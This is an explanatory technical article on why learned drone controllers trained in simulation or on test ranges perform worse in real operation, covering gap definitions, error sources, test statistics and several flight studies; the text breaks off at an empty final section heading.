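# The sim-to-real gap in autonomous drones: why systems that pass in simulation or on test ranges fail in operation

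## What the gap is and how it is measured

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies some or all of its mission without a person steering it. Developers do much of their work in simulators, computer models of a drone and its surroundings, because practice there is cheap and a crash breaks nothing. In *Learning to Throw*, Zhai, Raimondi and colleagues (2026) taught a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, to swing a tennis ball on a cord and throw it at a target. They simulated 4,096 copies of the drone at once and completed some 200 million steps of practice in about 70 minutes, equivalent to roughly 46 days of flying at 50 steps a second.

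When the same software flew the real drone, the ball landed a few centimetres further from the target than in simulation. That is a good result, as the performance of other systems drops far more between simulation and real flight. Some systems that fly well on a test range also fail once customers or soldiers use them. Engineers often call both problems the sim-to-real gap, which is too loose because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

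### The control loop

An autonomous drone runs a control loop. An estimator combines readings from sensors such as cameras, gyroscopes and satellite receivers into a best guess of where the aircraft is, how fast it is moving and which way it tilts. A decision rule turns that guess into a command, such as a total thrust and a rate of turn. Low-level control converts the command into motor speeds, the aircraft moves, and the sensors take new readings. The loop repeats many times a second, so an error at one stage carries into the next cycle.

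Developers program some of these stages by hand and let a computer learn others. A policy is the learned rule that turns sensor readings into commands. Most policies discussed here come from reinforcement learning, in which the computer tries out commands, receives a numerical score (the reward) and adjusts the policy to raise it.

The learned part of a drone's control system is often smaller than the word "autonomous" suggests. In *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026) trained a network that sets target thrust and turn rates 50 times a second on a 38-gram quadrotor. Programmed firmware then calculates the command for each motor and compensates for falling battery voltage. In *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal* (2026), the policy ran on a small onboard computer above PX4, a programmed autopilot. Cameras fixed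 in the laboratory tracked the drone and the gate, and a computer used their measurements to generate the image that the policy received.

### Three settings, two gaps

A drone's software runs first in simulation, then in controlled flight tests, and finally in operation. The controlled tests may take place in a laboratory hall or on a company's or army's test range, and their organisers choose the course, the weather and usually the targets. In operation, no one sets these conditions for the drone.

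The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The range-to-operation gap is the difference between a system's results in a controlled flight test and in actual use. Research papers mostly address the reality gap, and their real-world tests often take place in a room. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, for example, raced their drone in an area of 4.8 by 4.0 metres under motion-capture cameras. A team whose simulator matches such a room almost perfectly may still know very little about how the drone would perform on a windy street.

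Many drones fail in the field for reasons unrelated to simulated training. El Safany and Bromfield (2025), in *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control*, reviewed 60 British reports of drones losing control between 2015 and 2021. The leading cause was design and manufacturing errors, which can occur whatever software flies the aircraft and accounted for 22 events, about a third. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months with a Ukrainian team whose attack drones had a human pilot and no learned controller. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground, most often in the radio receiver or the video transmitter. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the sorties. Jamming is part of the range-to-operation gap, since a test range without jamming would not have revealed the problem, but changing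 the physics simulator would not have prevented those losses.

### The definitions

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give the definitions that the field now has in their most explicit form. They treat the world as a system that is in some state $s$ at each moment: for a drone, its position, speed, tilt, rotor speeds, the wind around it and anything else that bears on what happens next. The drone takes an action $a$, and a transition model $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The drone does not see the state itself. It receives observations, and an observation model $O$ gives the probabilities of what the sensors will read in each state. The simulator has its own versions of both models, and the gap between the two worlds consists mainly of two parts:

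$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\big[\,D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\big[\,D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

The dynamics gap, $G_{\text{dyn}}$, measures how far the simulator's probabilities for the next state are from the real ones, given the same state and action. $D$ is any measure of distance between probability distributions, and the dot stands for all possible next states. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over whatever its subscript specifies, here the states and actions as they occur in the real environment $\mathcal{M}_r$. The perception gap, $G_{\text{perc}}$, is the same comparison for sensor readings, averaged over the real states $\mathcal{S}_r$.

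Because of the averaging, a simulator can be badly wrong about upside-down flight without affecting either number, as long as the real drone never turns over. If a bolder policy does turn the drone over, the gap grows even though the simulator hasn't changed.

The performance gap is a different quantity. It belongs to one policy, written $\pi$, and compares how well that policy does in the two worlds:

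$$J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\mathcal{M})}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,\pi(b_t))\Big], \qquad G_{\text{perf}} = \big|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi)-J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\big|$$

Here $\tau$ is one complete flight, a sequence of states, observations and actions, and $p(\tau\mid\pi,\mathcal{M})$ is the probability of that flight when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\mathcal{M}$. $R$ is the reward at each time step $t$, up to the last step $T$ (here a number, not the transition model). The belief $b_t$ is the drone's running estimate of the state, built from past observations and actions. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expected return $J$ is the total discounted reward averaged over many flights. The performance gap is the absolute difference between $J$ in the simulated environment $\mathcal{M}_s$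 and $J$ in the real one.

In practice, people measure the performance gap in the units of the task. Zhai and colleagues threw the ball 8,192 times in simulation with their best policy, with a mean error of 4.3 cm. They then threw it thirty times at each of three targets with the real drone, and the error was about 3.6 cm larger than in simulation at every distance. Because the definition uses an absolute value, it also counts cases where the real drone does better than the simulated one. In *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an early case of a learned policy on a real quadrotor, researchers threw the drone into the air by hand and replayed the same launch in simulation, and the real drone was more stable.

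The reality gap is harder to measure because the explicit form of $T_{\text{real}}$ is unknown. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one substitute, the replay error, in which developers record a real flight, feed the same commands into the simulator, and average the squared distance between the recorded and simulated states. Another is the correlation between simulated and real scores across many policies. A value near 1 means that policies that score better in the simulator usually also score better in reality, which is what a developer choosing between policies needs to know.

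Either of the two gaps can be large while the other is small, so a simulator's accuracy does not reliably predict how well its policies will perform. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a bug, discovered after successful flights against virtual targets, that had made turning about twice as hard in the simulator as in reality. The policy flew successfully despite this large reality gap. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) found the reverse with a four-legged robot and a neural-network simulator. Singh adjusted 18 copies of the simulator so that each predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. The policies were tested in a second, conventional physics simulator rather than on hardware, so the result is evidence about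 prediction and control in general more than about any real machine.

### Where the reality gap comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. Each has a familiar form in drones.

The battery is a good example of the gap in dynamics. Its voltage falls as it empties and dips further whenever the motors draw heavy current, so a turn that is possible in the first minute may be impossible in the fifth. Simulators rarely include this, because the voltage depends on load, temperature, age and recent history. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues modelled it and gave the policy the voltage as an input. On a fast circle at 3.84 metres per second, the mean tracking error was 8.5 cm for a policy without that input and 7.2 cm for one with it. At 4.08 metres per second, the simulator still underestimated the real drone's errors, and the real motors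 hit their limits more often than the simulated ones.

One example of the gap in perception involves depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view. Simulated depth images tend to be clean or to carry random noise of a fixed size. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that outdoors, at ranges above 20 metres and in changing light, readings jumped about near the edges of objects that stood far in front of their background. A drone must avoid these edges. The paper also reports that blurring the simulated images came closest to reproducing the real defect.

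Actuation covers everything between a command and the force it produces. A simulated motor often reaches its new speed instantly. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) reports that real motors on very small drones have a time constant of about 0.15 seconds, which means they complete only about two thirds of a speed change in that time. A policy trained without this lag corrects again before its first correction has taken effect, so the drone overshoots and swings more and more widely.

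System design, the least visible of the four, includes message delays, safety cut-outs, and parts of the software running at different rates. *FlightBench* (2024), a comparison of navigation methods, used a setup where messages between programs arrived about 45 milliseconds late. Training with random delays of 25 to 50 milliseconds improved both success rate and progress by more than 50% for two of the learned methods.

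These causes are hard to tell apart because they produce the same symptoms. The fixed-wing aircraft in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) pitched up and down so strongly on its early flights that the team had to halve the controller's outputs to keep it in the air. This had not happened in the simulator. The researchers first suspected the aerodynamics and cut the simulated pitch damping to a tenth. But training a controller with a delay of 100 milliseconds instead of 10 almost entirely removed the swinging, even though they thought the true delay was well below 100. In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), the success rate for flying through a moving gap fell from 99.3% in the training simulator to 81% in a more detailed one, and the real drone had further failures.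 The researchers suspected the dynamics but had too few flights to rule out perception or the starting position.

The cleanest way to measure what a part of the simulator contributes is to remove it, retrain the policy and test it in flight. Zhai and colleagues did this with four parts in turn, testing each retrained policy on throws at a target two metres away.

| Simulator used for training | Mean landing error on the real drone |
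|---|---|
| Complete | 8.8 cm |
| Motors respond instantly | 25.4 cm |
| Cord replaced by a rigid rod | 30.6 cm |
| No aerodynamic drag or rotor inflow | 34.2 cm |
| Simplified low-level controller | 38.6 cm |

Each reduced version had only five throws, which is too few to rank the last four rows reliably but enough to show that the effect is large. Any one omission made the error roughly three times as large or more. Omitting the low-level controller, which is ordinary software rather than part of the physics, increased the error most.

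### Why training seeks out the simulator's errors

A simulator's errors don't cancel out, even if some raise a policy's score and others lower it. Training searches for high scores, so it favors policies that exploit the errors that raise them.

For example, suppose two policies both deserve a score of 10, but the simulator independently scores each one point too high or too low, with equal chance. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring policy will see an 11 three times out of four and a 9 otherwise. The chosen policy's simulated score therefore averages 10.5, although its true score is 10. With ten such policies, the highest score is almost always 11, and reinforcement learning compares far more than ten.

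Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias and prove that it never runs the other way:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big]-\max_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]\ \ge\ 0$$

The symbol $\theta$ is the policy's adjustable numbers, and $\xi$ is the physical settings of one simulated world, such as mass, friction or delay. $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the policy's expected return in that world, and $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ is its average over $n$ worlds drawn at random. The left-hand term is the score that the winning policy gets, on average, in the worlds used to select it. The right-hand term is the best score any policy could achieve across the whole range of worlds. The result holds even when the simulator's errors are as likely to be too high as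 too low. Drawing more worlds shrinks the estimated shortfall, which is one reason for domain randomisation, or training over many randomly varied simulators. The proof assumes that the real aircraft lies within the range of variation, so it doesn't cover effects that the designers left out of every simulator.

The search can also exploit outright bugs in the simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists common ones in drone simulators: movement applied twice in each time step, one user assigned to several drones at once, and radio models that reward a drone for hovering in a physically impossible place. It recommends first running crude hand-written policies, including one that does nothing, to see whether any of them gets an impossible score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems surprising their makers, and one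 of its categories covers systems that broke the intended limits of their training environment.

The simulators that Singh trained from scratch learned from a 200-second recording of a robot walking without falling. Their networks therefore predicted what happens in a fall without any examples to learn from. In the physics test, every policy trained in these simulators made the robot fall over or stand still.

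*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls it inevitable that a policy will exploit even the tiniest inaccuracies in its simulator. That is probably too strong. The bug in the fixed-wing simulator gave the policy nothing to exploit, because it made the task harder than reality, and the policy had to learn to manage with less turning ability than it would have in real flight. The dangerous errors are those that make simulated flight too easy. Some developers deliberately make the simulation harder than reality, as the fixed-wing team of 2021 did by exaggerating the delay.

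### New places and opponents

Even a simulator that is accurate about everything it contains can leave a drone unprepared for conditions it does not contain. Distribution shift is a change between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those it meets in use. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, gives the example of a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast. Almost everything its sensors pick up there looks different, although the physics of flight is the same.

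Military drones face an adversary, a source of shift that no physics engine models. DSIAC notes that an adversary's real-world behavior is often impossible to model precisely. Unlike wind, an enemy also adapts to the drone. An enemy who loses vehicles to it will look for its radio frequency, hang nets, change the paint or shoot earlier. In the notation above, $T_{\text{real}}$ and $O_{\text{real}}$ now depend on which drones the enemy has been facing, so they change in response to attempts to match them.

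The war in Ukraine has gone through several such rounds. Jamming made radio-controlled drones unreliable, so both armies began to control some drones through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Jajcay reports that the cable snags on obstacles and that the drone can hardly circle or double back. Two analysts quoted by the Kyiv Independent judged that Russia had narrowed Ukraine's lead in drones during 2025 and later lost ground again, partly because it lost the use of the Starlink satellite network. A test against last year's jammers therefore does not show how a drone will perform against current ones.

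### What a run of test flights can prove

A drone that completes 20 test flights without a failure could have a true failure rate of zero, but a drone that fails on average once in 20 flights would also pass this test more than a third of the time. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in at least a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%.

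For a run without failures the calculation is short. If the drone fails with probability $p$ on each flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of $n$ clean flights in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, calculates the upper bound on the failure rate as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 flights without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one flight fails, the 300 rises to roughly 470. By the survey's figures, distinguishing a drone with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% success rate takes about 356 trials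 of each, at the usual statistical standards.

The measured failure rate depends on what counts as a flight. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues reported 27 races, totaling 252 laps, without a crash. If each lap counts as a flight, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1.2% per lap. But laps in the same race share a battery, a calibration and a starting condition, so they are not independent, and the race is the safer unit. The 27 races were also divided among three policies, and nine races by one policy without a crash are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28% per race. The researchers were comparing lap times and made no claim about reliability, and few research teams fly enough to make one. The choice of denominator matters just as much in war. Jajcay's team hit its target in 43% of the sorties it launched, but in 20 to 30% of missions when he included those it had to decline.

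*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) states formally that the test environments must be independent draws from the distribution of real environments in which one wants to know the policy's performance. Matching that distribution is harder than achieving independence, and a test range hardly ever does it. Suppose a drone never fails in calm air but fails on half its flights in strong wind, and one in ten of its flights in service will meet strong wind. Its failure rate in service will be 5%. A team that flies only on calm days can log 300 flights without a failure and report a rate below 1%, which is correct for calm days. Another 2,700 calm flights without a failure would lower that bound to 0.1% but would not correct the error of leaving out windy days.

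Weather records show how often strong winds blow in a given place, so testers can schedule flights in proportion or weight their results afterwards to match. No such records exist for the jamming that an enemy will adopt after encountering the drone.

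## A learned flight controller in real wind and on new airframes

When wind pushes a drone off its planned path, the controller has to correct for it. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, trained a policy in simulation to do this and flew it outdoors on a real drone. They then repeated the same flights in the simulator, using their estimate of the wind that day, to give an early measurement of the performance gap between simulation and outdoor flight. In 2025 and 2026, several teams went further and flew simulation-trained policies on real aircraft with no additional training, called zero-shot transfer. Some of the newer policies also adapt during flight.

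### Five flights at Fort Devens

The real drone was a DJI S100 with eight rotors, about 1.25 metres across and weighing around 10 kg. The simulator modelled the Tarot T-18, a different aircraft of nearly the same size and weight. Both had to fly in straight lines between waypoints.

A conventional controller turned the distance to the next waypoint into a target velocity, and the target velocity into tilt and thrust. The learned policy could only adjust the target velocity, twice a second and by at most 1 metre per second along each horizontal axis. This limits how much harm the policy can do, but also how much wind it can counteract.

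The policy received 17 numbers describing the drone's motion, its distance from the line and from the next waypoint, and the estimated force of the wind. A separate neural network estimated that force from the previous second of flight. The reward fell as the drone moved away from the line.

The team planned for transfer from the start, varying the wind and the direction of flight between practice flights and adding noise to the simulated measurements. They also limited how often the policy could receive data and act, to imitate the delay of a link to a computer on the ground.

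At Fort Devens in Massachusetts, the researchers flew a short E-shaped course four times and a longer course with more complex turns once. To estimate the wind, they let the drone drift at a constant height and took its average velocity as the wind's. They then set the simulator's wind to this estimate, added random turbulence and flew the same courses in simulation.

| Course | Mean distance from the line | Largest distance | Time spent more than 2 m away |
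|---|---|---|---|
| E shape, simulated | 0.49 m | 2.00 m | 0% |
| E shape, real | 1.18 m | 4.62 m | 15.9% |
| Longer course, simulated | 0.54 m | 2.04 m | 0.2% |
| Longer course, real | 1.29 m | 4.99 m | 20.7% |

On both courses, the real drone's mean distance from the line was about 2.4 times the simulated drone's. This is an increase of roughly 140%, although the figure in the paper's abstract is around 100%. In simulation, the drone almost always stayed within the required 2 metres of the line, while the real drone spent between a sixth and a fifth of its time outside that limit.

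The researchers suggest that a 5-metre corridor may be acceptable in practice, and no flight left it. But on the longer course the drone came within 1.3 cm of the limit, and one flight is little evidence that the next would stay inside. The wind was also light, at about 1.1 metres per second for the E-shaped flight plotted in the paper and 4.3 for the longer course.

The paper reports no flights with the policy switched off, so its results do not show how much of the performance came from the policy and how much from the conventional controller. The policy's adjustments did mostly oppose the estimated wind force, as they should.

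### Where the extra error came from

To find the cause, Coursey and colleagues took each measurement in turn and compared its distribution in simulated and real flights. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the simulated and real distributions, and $M$ is their average. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)$ is a standard measure of how far $P$ is from $M$, calculated by summing $P\ln(P/M)$ over all possible values. The divergence is 0 when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and about 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, when they do not overlap.

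Positions and velocities had similar distributions in simulation and in real flight, but yaw, the compass direction of the drone's nose, did not. In the simulator the nose always pointed the same way, whereas the real drone's autopilot software, ArduPilot, turned it towards each new waypoint. The wind-force network gave its estimates relative to the drone's body, so they changed whenever the drone turned, even in a steady wind.

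A second test pointed to the same cause. The team trained a neural network on simulated flights to predict the drone's next state from its current state and the policy's action. On real flights, the network's largest errors came when the drone flew south, with its nose pointing opposite to its heading in simulation.

The simulator also used the team's own version of the conventional controller, while the real drone ran ArduPilot. Both differences come from system design rather than the physics of wind. The evidence for yaw is indirect because the team did not fly again with the heading held fixed. They also note that simulated gusts sometimes turned the drone during training, which may have made the policy partly robust to changes in heading.

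*Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026), a simulation study, found that the level of detail in the training wind made little difference to how robust the policies were. This supports the view that the wind model is rarely the main problem. The study therefore attributes the remaining gap to the motors, propellers, sensor noise and delays, though it did not test this in flight. It makes an exception for very small drones, which have little speed to spare against the wind, and recommends that they use an onboard wind estimate instead of relying on a fixed policy.

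### Measuring the aircraft

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-Fly*, combine four remedies in one procedure: system identification, delay compensation, noise modelling and domain randomisation.

System identification means measuring the real aircraft to set the simulator's parameters. The team weighed their drone, measured its arms and built a digital model of its components to calculate its resistance to rotation, to within 10%. They then mounted a motor and propeller on a test stand and raised the throttle in steps from 0 to 100%, recording the thrust at each motor speed. Sudden changes between 5% and 95% throttle revealed how quickly the motor responded. Two short equations carry these measurements into the simulator:

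$$f=k_0+k_1\Omega+k_2\Omega^2,\qquad \frac{d\Omega}{dt}=\frac{\Omega_{\text{cmd}}-\Omega}{\kappa}$$

Here $f$ is the thrust of one rotor, $\Omega$ is its speed, and $k_0$, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are numbers fitted to the test-stand data. $\Omega_{\text{cmd}}$ is the speed the controller commanded, and $\kappa$ is the motor's time constant, which is 0.035 seconds for this drone.

A test stand cannot reveal delays in software and radio links, so Sun and colleagues commanded a sudden change in the real drone's rate of turn and recorded the response. They gave the simulated drone the same command, then added delay and adjusted its low-level controller until the two responses matched. The delay was about 90 milliseconds when a ground computer ran the policy and under 30 milliseconds when an onboard computer did.

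Noise modelling adds realistic errors to the simulated sensor readings. The team found that they needed it when the policy relied on a depth camera, but not when the policy received the drone's position and speed directly.

After measuring the aircraft this carefully, the researchers varied only its starting state and surroundings, such as the position of a gate or the shape of a landing pad, and did not randomise its physical properties. The policies flew tasks from hovering to racing without further training. The paper shows the match between simulation and flight mostly in plots and photographs, so it gives no error figures to compare with those from Fort Devens.

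Developers can also change the aircraft to suit the simulator. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) describes consumer-grade flight controllers as hard to simulate because they contain complex mechanisms to keep the drone stable. The researchers tuned the real controller until its delay was fairly consistent, then randomised the simulated controller's response to cover what remained.

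### Training on many simulated aircraft

System identification describes one aircraft at one time, and a heavier load or a new propeller makes the measurements out of date. Domain randomisation instead prepares the policy for a whole range of aircraft. If $J(\theta,\xi)$ is again the expected return of policy $\theta$ in a simulated world with settings $\xi$, training looks for

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

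The new element is $p(\xi)$, the distribution from which the developer draws the settings. Each practice flight in the simulator has a new mass, motor delay or wind, and training improves the policy's average score over all the flights.

The variations used in simulation are often modest. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* varied the drone's mass and resistance to rotation by 10% in either direction and added 5% random noise to its simulated movement to represent wind and control errors.

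A wider range covers more real aircraft but makes the policy more cautious. Suppose half the simulated drones have strong motors and half have weak ones. A steep turn scores 10 with strong motors, but with weak ones the drone crashes and scores −20. A gentle turn scores 6 with either. Without information about the motors, the policy should choose the gentle turn, because the steep one averages −5. With that information, it could turn steeply with strong motors and gently with weak ones, for an average of 8, which is 2 points higher than always turning gently.

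But the formula does not guarantee caution, because it maximises an average. If only one simulated drone in ten had weak motors, the steep turn would average 7, more than the gentle one. The policy would then crash every drone with weak motors, even though the training had included them.

Performance can also fall before conditions leave the training range. In *ASTER*, Cao, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a quadrotor to fly upside down with a weight hanging from a cable, varying both the weight and the cable's length by up to 20%. In simulated tests, the success rate was 98.5% with the standard cable, 82.5% with one 20% longer, the limit of the training range, and 56% with one 40% longer. With a cable 40% shorter, equally far outside the range, the rate was 96.5%. A shorter cable makes the task easier, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

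Even a very wide range of simulated conditions cannot cover a factor that the developers never thought to vary. Coursey and colleagues, for example, randomised the wind but commanded every simulated drone to face the same way.

### Policies that adapt in flight

A policy can avoid much of the performance loss caused by caution if it identifies what kind of aircraft it is flying. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) trained a single policy that flew ten real quadrotors, weighing 32 g to 2.4 kg, without retraining.

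The researchers generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors, with masses between 20 grams and 5 kg and maximum thrusts between 1.5 and 5 times their weight, and trained a separate "teacher" policy for each. They then trained a single "student" policy to reproduce the motor commands of all 1,000 teachers. The student had only the sensor readings, its own past commands and a small memory. It did not receive the aircraft's mass or thrust, so to match the right teacher it had to infer the aircraft's properties from how the aircraft responded.

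The researchers confirmed this by examining the memory during simulated flights. A linear formula applied to its contents predicted the thrust-to-weight ratio, accounting for about 95% of the variation between aircraft. The policy has only 2,084 parameters, which stay fixed in flight while the memory changes. Adaptation is therefore fast and needs little enough computation to run on the processors of very small drones.

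The general policy was only slightly less accurate than a specialised one. On a Crazyflie, a research quadrotor of about 35 grams, its typical error around a fast figure-eight was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for a policy trained only for the Crazyflie.

The policy also handled some conditions outside its training. It flew a drone with both two-blade and three-blade propellers, although each simulated drone in training had four identical propellers. In another simulator, it controlled a quadrotor whose thrust was about 12 times its weight, but with a large error in height. Tracking became excellent once the researchers capped the thrust-to-weight ratio at 5, so the error came from exceeding the training range.

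They also flew one of the larger drones outdoors in a wind of about 7 metres per second, with gusts up to 10, considerably stronger than the wind at Fort Devens. They saw no sign of instability at ground speeds of up to 10 metres per second. This is evidence that the drone stayed under control, but it doesn't show how closely the drone kept to its path.

Some of the smaller drones bobbed slowly up and down. These drones received their velocity from a motion-capture system, and Eschmann and colleagues suspected that a communication delay caused the bobbing. They reproduced it in simulation by delaying the velocity signal by 10 to 30 milliseconds. Blending in readings from the drone's own accelerometer greatly reduced the bobbing.

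The researchers concluded from this that delays in firmware and state estimation hurt transfer more than errors in the physical model. But their adaptive policy can compensate for wrong parameters, so the conclusion may not hold for every task. When Zhai and colleagues left out drag or motor lag in their ball-throwing experiment, the real drone's error grew by a factor of roughly three or more.

A controller can instead estimate the disturbance explicitly. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) added a network that estimates the outside forces on the drone from its recent states and commands. They needed only a few seconds of real flight data to calibrate it. With this method, a Crazyflie kept to its path better than with the baselines, despite added mass, lopsided loads and a swinging weight.

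Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Fly*, go further and retrain the policy during flight. A drone takes off with a policy trained on a very simple physical model. A computer on the ground records the last few seconds of flight. Every three seconds, it updates a residual model that corrects the simulator's predicted acceleration. Every five seconds, it retrains the policy in the corrected simulator, which takes about 1.5 seconds, and the drone switches to the new version.

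The main measurements come from a detailed simulator, where Pan and colleagues applied a constant disturbance of 2 metres per second squared along each axis. The drone settled 1.23 metres from its hovering target without adaptation and 0.105 metres from it with adaptation. They compared these results with those of DATT, a method that combines domain randomisation with a running estimate of the disturbance. DATT had been trained on disturbances of up to 1 metre per second squared along each axis. It hovered with an error of 0.231 metres under the stronger disturbance and crashed when following a circle or a figure-eight.

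Under a disturbance of 0.5, well within DATT's training range, the two methods hovered equally well, but DATT flew the circle more accurately, with an error of 0.04 metres compared with 0.135 for the other method. Randomisation therefore worked better in some of the conditions it covered, while retraining worked better in conditions that randomisation did not cover.

In real flights, the team bolted a stand to a 190-gram quadrotor, raising its weight to 260 grams, and aimed a fan at it. The policy compensated after two or three updates, which took 10 to 15 seconds. That is fast enough for a new load or a steady wind, but a two-second gust can end before the first update. The old policy must also keep the drone in the air until the new one is ready.

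### What "close agreement" means

Cao and colleagues compared simulated and real flights in which the drone, carrying the hanging weight, flew either one vertical loop or two in a row. The policy received no training on real data. They conclude that the real drone's performance "aligns closely with simulation results".

| Measurement | Simulation | Real flight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop, time | 0.98 s | 1.34 s | 0.36 s (37% longer) |
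| Double loop, time | 2.87 s | 3.14 s | 0.27 s (9% longer) |
| Single loop, top speed | 3.83 m/s | 4.01 m/s | 0.18 m/s (5% faster) |
| Double loop, top speed | 7.05 m/s | 6.63 m/s | 0.42 m/s (6% slower) |

The real and simulated top speeds are close, but top speed describes only one instant of a flight. On the single loop, the real drone reached a higher top speed than the simulated one but took over a third longer, so it must have flown more slowly elsewhere or taken a longer path.

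The paper also states that the discrepancies shrink from the single to the double loop, and presents this as a sign that the policy stays consistent over longer tasks. The difference in times did shrink, but the difference in top speed grew. The paper gives one value for each measurement and no spread between flights, so these changes could be due to chance.

Whether a gap of 0.36 seconds is small depends on the task. If the aim is to complete a loop without the weight falling into the rotors, the real drone succeeded and the delay hardly matters. If the drone had to meet a moving object, the same delay could make it miss, because at 4 metres per second it travels 1.4 metres in that time. The result of the Fort Devens flights also depends on the tolerance, since they fail the 2-metre limit and pass the 5-metre one. A developer who sets the tolerance before the test does not have to decide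 afterwards which limit counts.

### Flying without motion capture

Many of these tests took place in rooms with motion capture, where fixed cameras track the drone. Cao and colleagues flew in an arena 5.5 by 5.5 metres and 2.5 metres high, and took positions and velocities from motion capture. Pan and colleagues also used motion capture, and the camera-based version of their policy received image points calculated from those measurements instead of images from a real camera. Such tests measure the gap in dynamics but largely remove the gap in perception.

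*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues, 2026) deliberately studies safe control apart from state estimation. The policy was given the drone's state and the position and size of every obstacle. In flights on a real quadrotor, it avoided virtual cylinders, with physical objects standing in for them in the room. This is a reasonable way to test control, but in operation a drone must find the obstacles itself.

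In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a quadrotor to take off from any orientation on the ground, including upside down, and settle into a hover. Its rotors can spin in reverse to push it off the ground. It measures its motion with an onboard inertial sensor, distance sensor and optical-flow sensor, a small downward-facing camera that tracks how the ground moves across its view.

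The team modelled the optical-flow sensor's faults in simulation. The readings arrived 0.02 seconds late, became noisier as the drone turned faster or came closer to the ground, and sometimes dropped out. During very fast motion they fell to zero, as real readings do when successive images no longer overlap.

Indoors, the real drone recovered in all ten trials without a disturbance, in eight of ten in wind, and in eight of ten with an added load. Ten successes in ten trials are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. In the undisturbed trials, the low-level controller closely matched the simulated timing, with recovery taking 1.29 seconds on average, compared with 1.26 in simulation. But the drone drifted sideways by 0.53 metres, about 50% more than the 0.35 metres in simulation. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of this to the optical-flow sensor, which the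 drone needs to detect sideways movement and which is hard to simulate.

That controller was itself an important remedy. It estimates the turning force from the actual motor speeds and corrects for disturbances before the policy has to deal with them. When the team replaced it with a simpler one, successes with the added load fell from eight in ten to four in ten.

The drone also recovered outdoors on several kinds of ground, including a slope, which was not part of its training. The researchers report that optical flow can degrade badly in poor light and over surfaces with little texture, so the indoor success rates may not hold at dusk or over fresh snow.

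## Obstacle avoidance trained on rendered images and tested in virtual courses

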